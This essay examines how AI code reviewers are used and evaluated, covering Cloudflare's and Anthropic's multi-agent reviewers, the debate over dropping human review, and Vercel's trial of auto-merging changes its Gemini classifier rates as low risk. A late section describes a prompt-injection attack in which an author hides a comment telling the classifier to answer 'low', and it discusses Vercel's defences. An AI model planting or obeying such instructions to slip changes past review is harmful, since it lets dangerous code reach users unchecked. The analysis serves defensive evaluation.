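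Approval might rise with reviewers' experience simply because models improved over the same period. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) tested this by including the calendar date in the analysis. The date made almost no difference, and the effect of experience remained, with 65% of reviewers showing a rise. But approval could also rise without anyone becoming careless, because reviewers learn which tasks an agent does well and how to describe them, and because those who have had bad results may stop using agents and drop out of the data. To show that scrutiny had declined, a study would have to find that experienced reviewers let through more bugs in comparable code.

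Agarwal and colleagues say this conflicts with their finding that more agent code is getting human review. Both trends could be real. A project may start requiring a person to approve every agent change, and that person may pay less attention to the fiftieth than to the first.

### Safeguard or formality

People who call review a formality can point to the fixes that maintainers merged without measuring, rising approval rates and the time that careful review takes. One practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues imagines an engineer reviewing 200 agent pull requests in a sprint, which often lasts two weeks. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 50 of the 80 working hours in two weeks. At two minutes each, they would take under seven hours, but two minutes isn't enough to understand most changes. If reviewers are going to skim, requiring their approval delays the merge, gives conflicts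 more time to appear and makes the code look safer than it is. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes reserving human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

This is a strong argument against requiring more approvals than people can properly give. It is a much weaker argument that human review has little to offer, because it mostly describes reviewers who have no time. METR's maintainers had time, and they rejected many fixes that had passed the tests. At Manji's startup, both engineers said their reviews mattered when they checked a change against something outside the diff. An agent could do some of that if the information is in the repository, but it can't look up a decision the team made in conversation and never wrote down.

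Reviewing a change may also help developers judge later ones. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads about review and found a recurring worry that shallow reviews make later reviews worse. A developer who skims an agent's code doesn't learn how it works, and is then less able to judge the next change to it. As one practitioner put it, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". Agarwal and colleagues offer this as a theory to test, and their sources include companies with products to sell. If the theory is right, the damage would build up over months, so a team that dropped human review and watched its revert rate for a few weeks could easily miss it.

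A team can roughly estimate what its reviews achieve by counting how often, in its last hundred agent pull requests, a person's comment changed the code or stopped the merge. If that happened twice, its reviewers would probably do more good by spending the same hours on ten carefully chosen changes. The count leaves out anything reviewers learned from the other ninety-eight, so the team could also ask them to explain how a few of those changes work.

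## AI reviewers in place of human ones

Reviewers who have two minutes for each change won't find many problems, so some companies now have an AI reviewer read every change first. As long as a person still approves each one, this is an extra check. But some systems also approve changes themselves, and whether that is safe depends on how many problems they miss that a person would have caught.

### How an AI review runs

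Cloudflare, a company that runs a large internet network, first tried the simplest design: put the diff in a prompt and ask a model to find bugs. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), the result was vague suggestions, syntax errors that didn't exist, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. Cloudflare and Anthropic now both divide the work into steps:

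1. Several agents read the change and the code around it at the same time, each looking for a different kind of problem, such as security holes or slow queries.
2. Another agent tries to confirm each reported problem, for example by tracing how the program uses the changed lines, and drops those that don't hold up.
3. The system combines reports of the same problem.
4. It ranks the rest by severity and posts them on the pull request.

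Suppose a pull request converts a shop's prices from euros to cents but leaves the free-delivery condition at `total > 100`. Two agents report the mistake, one while checking the logic and the other while checking which files depend on prices. A third agent warns that the totals of very large orders might be too big for the program to store. The confirming agent works out that a two-euro order now counts as 200 and gets free delivery, so the developer sees a single comment about that mistake. The confirming agent drops the warning about large orders because the shop doesn't accept any above 10,000 euros.

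Confirmation makes the comments worth reading, but the confirming agent can discard a real bug if it misreads the code. If the price conversion and the delivery rule are on separate branches, the system can find the problem only if it reads the combined code.

### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for the company's commercial reviewer, describes the same steps. By default, the agents look for bugs that would break a live product and ignore formatting and missing tests. They label each finding as important, minor or pre-existing, meaning the bug was there before the change. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15–25. Teams can add their own instructions, such as requiring a file and line number as evidence for any claim about how the code behaves.

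Code Review cannot approve or block a change. Its CI check always ends as neutral, even if the review finds an important bug or crashes. A team that wants important bugs to block the merge has to write its own check that reads the number of findings.

When Anthropic launched Code Review, it wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that approval was "still a human call". In November 2026 it released a beta of Claude Approvals, a separate agent that approves changes under a policy the team keeps in its repository. Help Net Security reports that the policy can take Code Review's findings into account. A change can reach main without any person touching it if the policy is permissive enough and GitHub's auto-merge is on, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). Anthropic recommends that most customers first run the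 agent in observe-only mode and warns that it may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities, as ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* notes.

A team that wants a person to review its code also has to check its GitHub settings. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* points out that requiring a certain number of approvals isn't enough, because GitHub can count a bot's approval as one of them. The guide recommends requiring approval from a code owner.

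Anthropic's Claude Code team gives its AI reviewer more power than the standard product has. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes agents that look for bugs and others that vote on each finding. The system posts a finding only if enough of the voters agree, and the finding then blocks the merge until someone fixes the problem or closes the comment with a reason, according to a Japanese summary, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*. A separate security review can also block the merge. If both reviews are clear, the team lets its lowest-risk changes merge without a person's approval.

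### Cloudflare's reviewer

Cloudflare reviews code with up to seven specialist agents and a coordinator. The coordinator removes duplicate findings, drops speculative ones and checks uncertain ones against the source code. Much of each agent's prompt lists what it should not report. The security agent, for instance, must ignore risks that depend on unlikely conditions. A change of ten lines or fewer normally gets only the coordinator and one general reviewer, while a change of more than 100 lines, or any change to a security-related file, gets all the specialists.

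The coordinator then follows fixed rules. It approves a change that has only suggestions, or a few warnings with no risk to the live product. If several warnings together suggest a risk, it withdraws any approval it gave earlier. If there is a critical problem, it blocks the merge. A person can force an approval by commenting `break glass`.

| System | Can it approve? | Can it block a merge? |
|---|---|---|
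| Anthropic's Code Review | No | Only through a check the team writes itself |
| Claude Approvals | Yes, within the team's policy | Yes, if the team requires its approval |
| Claude Code team's own reviewer | Low-risk changes need no person once it finds nothing open | Yes, until someone fixes or answers every finding |
| Cloudflare's reviewer | Yes | Yes, for critical problems |

In the 30 days to 9 April 2026, Cloudflare ran 131,246 AI reviews on 48,095 merge requests. The median review took under four minutes and the average cost was $1.19, far less than Anthropic charges. Developers overrode the AI reviewer on 288 merge requests (0.6%).

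A low override rate doesn't mean that the other 99.4% of verdicts were right. A developer who disagrees can reply "won't fix", and the system then treats the finding as resolved, so developers seldom need the override. They also don't use it when the reviewer misses a bug. Cloudflare reports 159,103 findings but doesn't say what share of them were correct. It also says the security agent reported the highest proportion of critical problems, at 4%, but its table gives 8.6% for the general code quality agent.

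The system also checks changes against Cloudflare's written engineering standards. Reimann reports in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that the system flagged close to 230,000 violations in about four months and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them (7%). Only rules that contain the word "must" and that Cloudflare has separately decided to enforce can hold up a change. Developers complained about waiting several minutes for these findings, so Cloudflare is moving rules that a program can check mechanically into linters, which take milliseconds. Linters also seem better suited to these rules because they give the same answer every time.

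Cloudflare doesn't consider its AI review system a replacement for human review, "at least not yet". The agents often lack information about why a system has its current design, can't verify that every program that uses a changed interface has been updated, and struggle with bugs that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order.

### Anthropic's results

Anthropic reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began running Code Review on nearly all of them. That share measures how often a pull request got a comment, not how many bugs the reviewer found or missed, and wrong comments would raise it as much as right ones. Anthropic also says that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. This is encouraging, but rating a finding is optional, so a wrong one that a developer ignores doesn't affect the percentage.

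The other headline figure comes from *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, in which Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, estimates that the company's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. These bugs had all got past the checks in place at the time, so catching a third of them would be a real improvement. However, the review agents can draw on a memory of past incidents. If that memory included the incidents in the test, the agents may have looked up the answers, and Clinton doesn't say whether Anthropic ruled this out. The estimate also doesn't cover how many false alarms the same checks would raise.

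Even if the one-third figure is accurate, it supports adding an AI reviewer much more than removing the human one. Suppose people catch 70 of 100 bugs, and an AI reviewer would catch 10 of the 30 they miss. Using both leaves 20 bugs. If the AI replaces the people, the result depends on how many of the other 70 it would also catch. A study of past incidents can't show that, because people caught those bugs before they could cause an incident. If the AI catches 60 of them, 30 bugs get through, the same as with people alone, and 50 get through if it catches only 40.

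### Is human review redundant?

Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues in *The End of Code Review* that human review is no longer necessary for quality control. His argument has three premises: agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost, having agents write code and people review it is a dead end, and human review of most routine changes now costs more than it is worth.

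Monperrus supports the premise that agents can serve every purpose of review by citing their success on SWE-bench and earlier studies of automated review comments. SWE-bench measures whether an agent can fix a known issue, but a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has described, so a high score is only indirect evidence. Monperrus more or less concedes this by putting a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers first in a list of open research questions. Without one, Monperrus writes, claims about which is better "rest on proxy evidence".

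Review also has purposes other than finding bugs. One is knowledge transfer, for which Monperrus suggests that agents write explanations on demand. These would probably help a newcomer more than a hurried colleague's comments do, but they only help people who ask for them, whereas a reviewer is supposed to look at every change they review. The paper recommends pair programming and mentoring to replace the conversations that would be lost, but these take up some of the time saved by dropping review. It also lists team awareness as a purpose of review but never explains how agents would provide it.

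The case against having people review agents' code rests partly on volume. This part is convincing, since reviewers with too many changes to read will skim them. Monperrus also argues that human review of agents' code gives no real assurance because it becomes a rubber stamp, but cites only one source for this, from 2015, before coding agents existed. More recent studies of rising approval rates fit the claim but don't prove it. The maintainers in METR's study, however, rejected many fixes that had passed the tests.

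Monperrus also claims that review loses its independence when an agent writes the code. As a general claim, this seems backwards to me, since a human reviewer has different weaknesses from the agent. Independence is a bigger problem when another copy of the same model reviews the code.

Monperrus cites research that developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. Agents' reviews usually cost less than a person's time, and at Cloudflare's prices they cost far less. Anthropic's reviews take 20 minutes, and a language model can give different answers about the same code, so Monperrus is wrong to say that agents' reviews are instantaneous and deterministic.

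Whether human review is worth its cost then depends on how often a person catches something that the tests and agents missed, and how much damage it would have done:

```
worth reviewing if  chance of catching a missed bug × cost of that bug  >  cost of the review
```

If a review takes $50 of someone's time and a serious bug in the payment code costs $10,000, review pays for itself if it catches one such bug in every 200 changes. On an internal page where a bug costs $500, it would have to catch one in every ten changes. Monperrus has no data on how often human reviewers catch such bugs, so the paper can't show whether review is worth its cost. The premise is probably true for the internal page and false for the payment code.

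The conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. Besides high-risk and regulated code, Monperrus would keep human reviewers for changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. This exception could cover a great many changes. For example, a new timeout looks like a routine edit, and the diff doesn't show that a colleague found out last month that users leave after six seconds.

One of the paper's rebuttals deserves more weight. Critics say that only people can judge whether a change suits the long-term design, and Monperrus replies that reviewing individual diffs is a poor way to judge that and that teams should review designs separately. Cloudflare does something similar with an agent that, according to Reimann, has checked almost 600 technical designs against the company's standards to catch mistakes before anyone writes the code. The agent can only check designs against principles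 that somebody has written down, but a human reviewer who first sees the design in a finished pull request is too late to change much.

### When reviewers miss the same defects

Suppose an agent checks its own work and misses 30% of the defects, and an AI reviewer also misses 30%. If their misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% get past both. If they miss exactly the same defects, the reviewer adds nothing and 30% get through. For anything in between, let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical:

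```
share missed by both = 0.09 + 0.21 × ρ
```

When *ρ* is 0.5, 19.5% get through, more than twice as many as when misses are independent. No one has published a good estimate of *ρ* for coding agents and AI reviewers. Monperrus lists the question as urgent because a model may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

Running the same model again can still help, since some misses are random. Suppose a model never catches 15% of defects and randomly misses about 18% of the rest, for a total of about 30%. A second pass cuts the total to about 18%, but further passes can't bring it below 15%. To do better, the team needs a reviewer that catches different defects, which could be a person, a test or another company's model.

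Clinton writes that Anthropic's narrowly focused agents "do not share biases and blindspots". Danjou, in *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, describes a similar set-up, in which several agents criticize each change from different angles, but says these agents share blind spots because they share a base model. Danjou is probably closer to right. A separate prompt can stop an agent from missing a database problem while checking variable names, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

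Models from different companies can also miss the same defect if they work from the same wrong instructions, such as a ticket that misstates the shop's free-delivery rule.

### A second company's model

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer who blogs as paddo (2026) gives some evidence of how much a second model adds. After Claude reviews a change, paddo has OpenAI's Codex, xAI's Grok or Google's Gemini review it too, and Claude then checks their findings against the code. Five weeks of logs included 51 of these second reviews. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. The serious bugs included a refund that the program counted twice after a payment timed out, and a flaw that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

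The log doesn't show how often Claude misses a serious bug in a change. The 57% (29 of 51) is a share of reviews, and the serious bugs came from only about ten changes. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Claude ran at medium effort, and developers sometimes added commits between the two reviews, so some of the bugs may not have existed when Claude looked. A small model extracted the counts, and paddo only spot-checked them. paddo calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark", which seems fair.

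The log also lacks a control group. If Claude had reviewed those changes a second time, it might have found many of the same bugs, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from a different model and how much from a second look. Claude's role as judge actually gives some reason to suspect the second look. It confirmed the bugs once another model had pointed them out, so it was able to recognize them and had simply not found them on its own. (If there were bugs that Claude couldn't recognize even then, it would have thrown them out as false, and they wouldn't be in the count.)

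This fits Danjou's main argument for using AI reviewers that aren't individually reliable. The author of a change has to get every part of it right, but a reviewer is useful if it points out one thing worth checking. If six agents each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a bug, at least one will notice it 88% of the time. Danjou accepts that the real figure is lower because agents share blind spots.

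Someone also has to separate the real findings from the false ones, and that step loses some bugs. If a finding needs two votes out of three, and each voter recognizes a real bug 80% of the time, about 90% of the real findings are kept. The 88% then falls to 79%. Requiring more votes would reduce false alarms but lose more real bugs.

Danjou admits that he can't prove his agents catch more than he would alone. He relies on automated checks that he has read himself, and on a final look at each change for things the agents couldn't know, such as a customer who left over an earlier version of the feature or an agreement in a chat thread to leave a module alone. He no longer reads every line, but he is still a human reviewer because he decides whether each change makes sense for the company.

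### More than 50 rounds overnight

An AI reviewer can block a change after finding one fault, but fixing that fault may not make the change correct. The reviewer has to check again after each fix, and it may find another fault. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request at Anthropic went through more than 50 rounds of automated review in a single night. At the prices Anthropic charges customers, 50 full reviews would cost roughly $750–1,250.

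A loop like this can continue even when every finding is correct, because fixes can introduce new problems. If a change starts with five problems and each fix creates 0.5 new ones on average, the agents need about ten fixes. At 0.9 new problems per fix they need about 50, and at one or more the process may never end. In one of paddo's pull requests, every round found more bugs in the refund code. Many were real, but paddo thinks some may have come from the previous round's fixes.

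Bugs in old code can also prolong a review. InfoQ mentions an AI reviewer at Anthropic that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Some of those bugs may be worth fixing, but if every finding blocks the merge, a two-line correction can turn into a clean-up of the whole file, which adds more new code to review. Labelling such bugs as pre-existing helps only if the author is allowed to fix them later.

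Both companies have ways to limit repeated reviews. Anthropic suggests that teams tell Code Review to report only important problems after the first round, so that a one-line fix doesn't reach "round seven on style alone". Cloudflare's coordinator receives its earlier findings and the developers' replies, so it doesn't have to start over. The average merge request there gets 2.7 reviews.

After the 50-round night, the Claude Code team set a limit of three rounds, paddo reports. The reviewer then stops and asks the author to rethink the change. This is sensible because code that still has serious bugs after three rounds of fixes may need a different design, and an agent told to fix one comment at a time is unlikely to propose one.

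## Vercel's trial of merging low-risk changes without a reviewer

Vercel, which hosts websites and develops the web framework Next.js, also tried letting low-risk changes merge without a person's approval, as the Claude Code team does. It ran the trial in its largest shared repository and published unusually detailed results. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) report in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that 671 low-risk changes skipped review and that Vercel later reverted none of them.

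All the figures come from Vercel, which has an interest in the result because it sells an AI code reviewer and charges for it by use. Others have since adopted similar systems. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that by November, Meta was merging low-risk changes automatically after safety checks, and PyTorch was letting an AI reviewer approve changes from PyTorch's own maintainers.

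### Half of the approvals had no comment

The repository contains Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages, dashboards and internal tools. It receives more than 400 pull requests a week, and before the trial a person had to approve every one. Pull requests took an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review. In 52% of cases the reviewer approved without commenting, and 18% of approvals came within five minutes.

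Phamous and colleagues conclude that mandatory review was already "theater". They distinguish alignment (agreeing on what to build and how) from verification (checking that the result works). They argue that most changes in a mature codebase need only verification, and that AI handles this well.

The 52% is weaker evidence than Vercel suggests. As in the GitHub surveys, a missing comment doesn't mean that nobody read the code, and authors may take more care when they know a colleague will look at their work. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) found comment-free reviews on 64.7% of pull requests in five large software projects, so Vercel's reviewers weren't unusually silent. These reviews were superficial 3.5 times as often as reviews with comments, but the study found no significant difference in how often developers reopened the related issues.

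### A risk label for every change

Vercel gives each pull request's diff, title and description to Google's Gemini model, which labels the change high or low risk. High-risk changes involve authentication (checking who a user is), payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure. Low-risk changes involve the appearance of pages, tests, documentation, reorganized code or features that are still switched off. The label therefore depends mainly on the type of change, whereas the model in Meta's *Diff Risk Score* (2025) predicts how likely a change is to cause an incident.

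Two fixed rules override Gemini. A pull request that changes 100 or more files always counts as high risk, and a change to any file protected by a code owner always needs a human reviewer.

The model has to quote lines from the diff first, then explain its reasoning, and give the label last. A language model writes its answer in order, so this makes it look for evidence before it commits to a label. For the timeout change from the earlier example, the answer might look like this:

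```
evidence:   + requestTimeout = 10000
rationale:  Changes one number in the dashboard's settings
changes:    settings.js: longer request timeout
risk:       LOW
```

This answer doesn't address whether 10000 is correct. Phamous and colleagues write that an agent "reviews and merges" low-risk changes, but the system they describe decides whether anyone needs to review them. Unlike Cloudflare's and Anthropic's reviewers, it doesn't search for bugs. If the person who wrote a low-risk change doesn't ask a colleague to look at it, the only remaining safeguards before the merge are that person's care and the repository's CI checks.

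This is also why an assessment costs only about 5.4 cents, compared with $1.19 for an average Cloudflare review. Vercel spends about $51 a week, which pays for roughly 940 assessments. That is more than two per pull request, probably because the classifier runs again when an author pushes new commits.

### Eight security changes in a hundred

Vercel tuned the classifier to produce false alarms rather than miss dangers, because a false alarm causes one unnecessary review, while a missed danger can put harmful code on the live site. It labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data integrity changes high risk, compared with 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes.

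So the classifier labels 8 out of 100 security changes low risk. Vercel's policy requires a person to review every security change, but without the code-owner rule all 8 could merge without anyone reading them. Some may be harmless, such as a corrected spelling on the login page. If, for illustration, one in twenty of the repository's 400 weekly changes concerned security, the classifier would label one or two of them low risk each week, or about 80 a year.

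The code-owner rule catches risky changes only in files that somebody has marked as sensitive, and Vercel doesn't report how many it catches. The rule probably works well for the login code. It would miss a change that accidentally made an ordinary dashboard page show one customer's data to another, if nobody had marked that page as sensitive.

The classifier also defaults to low risk when it finds no evidence of risk in the diff. Its preference for false alarms can still apply when the diff shows something worrying, in which case it leans towards high. But if the danger lies outside the diff, the model has nothing to quote and labels the change low risk, however cautiously it is tuned.

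Vercel had warned about such dangers a week earlier in *Agent responsibly*. In it, the engineer Matthew Binshtok describes a database query that passes its tests but reads every row of the live database, and a cache (a store of temporary data) that grows until its server fails. He writes that passing CI is no longer proof of safety, because an agent lacks information about how much traffic a system gets or which server is nearly full. A classifier that receives only the diff, title and description also lacks this information.

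Vercel could reverse the default and require evidence that a change is harmless before it merges without a reviewer. A diff that touches only style sheets or documentation would still qualify easily, while a new database query would go to a human reviewer. This would mean more reviews and probably a much smaller reduction in waiting time.

### Three phases and a loose limit

Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the classifier labelled every pull request, but the labels had no effect. The team spent about three weeks adjusting the prompt until the labels matched the team's own judgement well enough. In the second, Vercel Agent posted each label with its reasons, and engineers could click "Incorrect?" to report a mistake. The team added confirmed mistakes to the classifier's test cases. In the third, Vercel Agent approved low-risk changes, and its approval satisfied the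 branch protection rules. High-risk changes got a warning and still needed human review. Engineers could ask for a review of any change.

Before starting, Vercel also decided what would end the trial:

- a revert rate above 5.1%, three times the usual 1.7%;
- more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, again three times the usual number (a rollback restores an earlier version of the live site);
- negative sentiment in the team.

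Setting limits in advance is good practice, because a company that has already sped up its merges will be tempted to explain away bad results. But 5.1% is a very loose limit for changes that are supposed to be safe. The usual revert rate of 1.7% includes high-risk changes, and only 0.39% of the reviewed low-risk changes were reverted. Even if Vercel had applied the limit to unreviewed changes alone, the trial could have continued with 34 reverts among the 671.

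Phamous and colleagues also compare their result with a "1% safety threshold", which would have allowed only six. That is a much better limit, but they don't list it among their three conditions or say when they chose it.

### What changed during the trial

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to merge | 29 hours | 10.9 hours |
| Pull requests per active author per week | 2.6 | 3.8 |
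| Pull requests per reviewer per week | 13 | Just over 5 |
| Time to first review of large, high-risk changes | 24.7 hours | 9.0 hours |
| High-risk changes approved as a rubber stamp | 12.4% | 11.9% |
| Reviews that raised security concerns | 6.3% | 27.2% |
| Rollbacks per week | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Merge time fell a lot, but the average exaggerates what a typical author gained. The median was half an hour for changes that skipped review and 2.3 hours for those that didn't. At the 90th percentile, the difference was 58.3 hours. A minority of changes that waited for days therefore account for much of the average, and skipping review saved the most time on those. Part of the gap may also be because engineers asked for reviews of harder changes, which take longer anyway.

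The headline figure, that 58% of all changes skipped review, is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Phamous and colleagues report that 43% of low-risk changes still got a voluntary review, so 57% skipped it. Even if every change were low risk, no more than 57% of all changes could have skipped review over the same period. The 58% may describe later weeks, or it may be a share of low-risk changes instead of all changes.

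One rollback during the trial involved an incident caused by a change to redirects in middleware, code that handles requests before they reach a page. The classifier had labelled the change high risk, and a person had reviewed, approved and merged it. Phamous and colleagues write that the classifier caught the danger and the human let it through, but the classifier hadn't identified the fault. It had put the change in a class that needs careful review, along with many changes that caused no trouble. The incident shows that human approval doesn't guarantee a change is safe, and it supports sorting changes by risk. It provides no evidence about what happens when low-risk changes are merged without review.

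Vercel's evidence that reviewers gave high-risk changes more attention is also less clear than it claims. Reviewers reached large high-risk changes much sooner, but they had less than half as many pull requests to read, and the rubber-stamp rate hardly changed. The strongest sign of better reviewing is the rise in security concerns, which comes from 261 high-risk changes in what Phamous and colleagues call stage 2. If stage 2 is the second phase, reviewers still had to approve everything then, so the visible warning probably caused the improvement. In that case, a team could get the same benefit without skipping any reviews.

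### What zero out of 671 means

No reverts doesn't mean no risk. If each unreviewed change has a probability *r* of ending in a revert, independently of the others, then

```
chance of no reverts in 671 changes = (1 − r)^671
```

A team would see no reverts about a quarter of the time if *r* were 0.2%, but less than 2% of the time if *r* were 0.6%, so Phamous and colleagues give 0.6% as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If about 230 changes skip review each week, that means at most one or two reverts a week. Many teams would gladly accept this for documentation and styling changes in exchange for faster merges.

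The comparison with reviewed changes is much less informative. Vercel reverted 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that had a review. Suppose that review made no difference and the two reverts fell at random among all 1,184 low-risk changes. The chance that both would land in the reviewed group is

```
513/1184 × 512/1183 ≈ 19%
```

Both reverts fell in the reviewed group, but chance alone would produce that result about one time in five, so it doesn't show that skipping review is safer. It also doesn't rule out a substantial increase in risk. If skipping review doubled the probability of a revert, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group about 8% of the time.

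Phamous and colleagues claim only that skipping review made "no measurable difference", which is true, but the trial was so small that it was unlikely to detect one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.8%, Vercel would need nearly 6,000 changes in each group. At 400 pull requests a week, filling both groups would take more than half a year, even if the trial included every pull request in the repository.

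The fall in rollbacks has the same problem. Over four weeks, 2.8 and 1.9 a week would mean about 11 and 8 rollbacks, and numbers that small easily differ by three. (The stopping limit of 7.2 also implies a usual rate of 2.4 a week, not 2.8, though 1.9 is below both.)

Other companies' reports of zero problems need the same caution. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, reports no reverts or incidents from AI-approved changes at Rewind, a backup company. But the data cover two weeks, and the AI reviewer's approvals counted in only one of them. North asks readers to treat the numbers as directional.

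### Engineers chose which changes to have reviewed

Vercel let engineers decide when to ask for a review of a low-risk change, rather than assigning reviews at random. Engineers presumably asked more often when they were unsure. If so, the reviewed changes were riskier to begin with, which makes skipping review look safer than it is.

The engineers' judgement was also a safeguard. The trial tested a classifier combined with authors who could ask for a review, and they or their colleagues chose to have 43% of low-risk changes reviewed. The trial did not test abolishing these voluntary reviews to save more time, or letting agents open and merge changes without an engineer deciding whether a review was worthwhile.

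Vercel could compare reviewed and unreviewed changes fairly by requiring review for a random share of low-risk changes. This would slow merging a little.

The revert count also includes only harm that somebody noticed and chose to undo. It leaves out bugs that engineers fixed with another change, which is common, as well as pages that became slightly slower and third versions of functions that already existed twice. At Vercel's pace, 1,184 low-risk changes probably represent three to five weeks of work, so a cache that takes two months to fill its server wouldn't show up. Merging also shifted towards evenings and weekends, with the peak moving from 2–4 p.m. to 6–10 p.m. This is convenient for authors, but fewer colleagues may be around to notice a fault soon after the merge.

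The revert rate may miss problems that reviewers would have caught. In the trial, reviewers requested changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. If they had reviewed the unreviewed ones and objected at the same rate, they would have requested changes on about six, or 14 if the 0.9% is a share of all low-risk pull requests, including those nobody reviewed. None of these led to a revert, and the objections may have been minor.

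### If somebody tries to fool the classifier

The classifier reads text that the author of a change controls. Someone could hide an instruction in a code comment telling the model to answer "low", an attack known as prompt injection. Vercel's main defence is to give the model very little power. It can't run code, open files or contact other services. It can only choose between two labels, which lead to either an approval or a warning comment. If it returns anything else or crashes, the pull request goes to a person. (Vercel calls this failing open, although the merge stays blocked until someone approves it.)

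Other measures make an attack harder. The system removes invisible characters that could carry hidden instructions, and it never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors or other untrusted accounts. Each new version of the classifier must withstand three kinds of simulated attack before it goes live. Phamous and colleagues admit that no defence is absolute, and cite research in which attackers got past 12 published defences between 71% and 100% of the time.

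These limits protect Vercel well against a manipulated classifier taking actions it isn't allowed to take, but they do less to prevent misuse of the one action it is allowed. Phamous and colleagues describe the worst case as a single low-risk change getting approved automatically. But an attacker would want a dangerous change to be labeled low-risk, and once live, that code can do whatever the website's code can do. The fixed rules are more reliable here because hidden instructions can't alter a list of protected files or a count of changed files. They don't help if a short malicious change touches only unprotected files and comes from a trusted account.

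### The compliance argument

Companies that handle customers' data often have to show auditors that they control changes to their software, for example under SOC 2, a widely used auditing standard. Phamous and colleagues argue that such standards require a consistent process for authorizing, documenting, testing and approving changes, but don't require a colleague to read each one. Taylor, one of the three, is Vercel's head of governance, risk and compliance and helped design the trial. The three write that Vercel remained compliant throughout, but they don't quote an auditor's assessment.

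They also argue that the records improved. Under mandatory review, 52% of approvals contained no explanation, while every pull request now has a written risk assessment. This helps an auditor who wants to know why nobody reviewed a change. But the assessment contains a model's reasons for considering the change low risk, not evidence that the code works.

North makes a similar case at Rewind but adds a rule for changes written by agents. Rewind's AI reviewer can approve them, but only a person can merge them, and that person becomes accountable for them. North maps this rule to a SOC 2 requirement to separate duties. Phamous and colleagues describe no equivalent. Binshtok does expect engineers who put their name on a pull request to have read and understood it, but the classifier can't check whether they have.

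In *The Merge Is the Signature*, Voss wants automatic merges to be identifiable in the project's history so that nobody later mistakes one for a person's judgement. Vercel's system partly does this, because the approval comes from Vercel Agent and includes a rationale. But an auditor's report that only counts approved changes would not show which ones a person approved.

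## How other teams decide which changes need a person

Vercel sorts changes into those that need a human reviewer and those that don't. Some other teams still have a person approve every change, the Claude Code team asks for two people on its riskiest changes, and a few companies let agents ship changes to users. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, and none comes from a controlled comparison of two policies.

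### A person approves every change

One way to tighten review is to add a rule for code written with AI. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon, after a series of outages, had told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the report and said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. If Amazon is right, the reported rule would have done little about the causes of those outages. The rule also depends on who made the change, so it would require sign-off for a junior engineer's spelling correction but no extra check for a senior engineer's change to the payment code.

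Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring live systems, has a person approve every change, whether or not a person wrote it. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on a peak weekday rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. An average day has roughly half as many. Incidents also rose, from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second.

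Pull requests ran at roughly 2.5 times their earlier rate in both quarters. If incidents had grown in proportion, each quarter would have had about 46. The first quarter had fewer, which made incidents appear to be growing more slowly than pull requests, but the second had slightly more. Honeycomb now concludes that the two grow at about the same rate, which is a fair but imprecise reading of two quarters.

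Incidents at Honeycomb nearly tripled even though a person approved every change. The approvals may still have prevented some, since nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without them. The company also hired engineers and moved people to new projects during the same period. It hasn't published a measure of how severe the incidents were, but it reports no spectacular failures, such as an agent deleting a database. It credits this to barriers between components, limited access rights and the ability to switch features off.

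Honeycomb lets a bot write some changes without anyone directing it while it works. An engineer starts the bot from a ticket or by mentioning it in a review, and a person reviews and approves the result. Over four weeks in June, the bot wrote 70 merged changes, or 8.4% of the total.

It doesn't rule out automatic approval later, but it wants several things in place first:

- written rules that an AI reviewer can check a change against;
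- access for that reviewer to the design decisions, tickets and live data that a human reviewer would know about;
- fast tests whose results an agent can interpret;
- monitoring that traces a fault back to the pull request that caused it;
- a way to keep engineers informed about changes they no longer review.

The last item would replace some of the team awareness that review provides.

Many companies may not need to take this step yet. Honeycomb cites a study of roughly 400 companies by DX, a company that measures developers' productivity. AI use rose by 65% across those companies, but pull requests rose by only about 8%. A team with 8% more changes to read can probably still read them all.

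### Intercom approves a fifth of changes automatically

Intercom, which makes customer service software, was automatically approving 19.2% of its changes as of April, according to Honeycomb. Before it expanded the practice, it asked its auditors to confirm that an AI approval leaves the same evidence as a human one.

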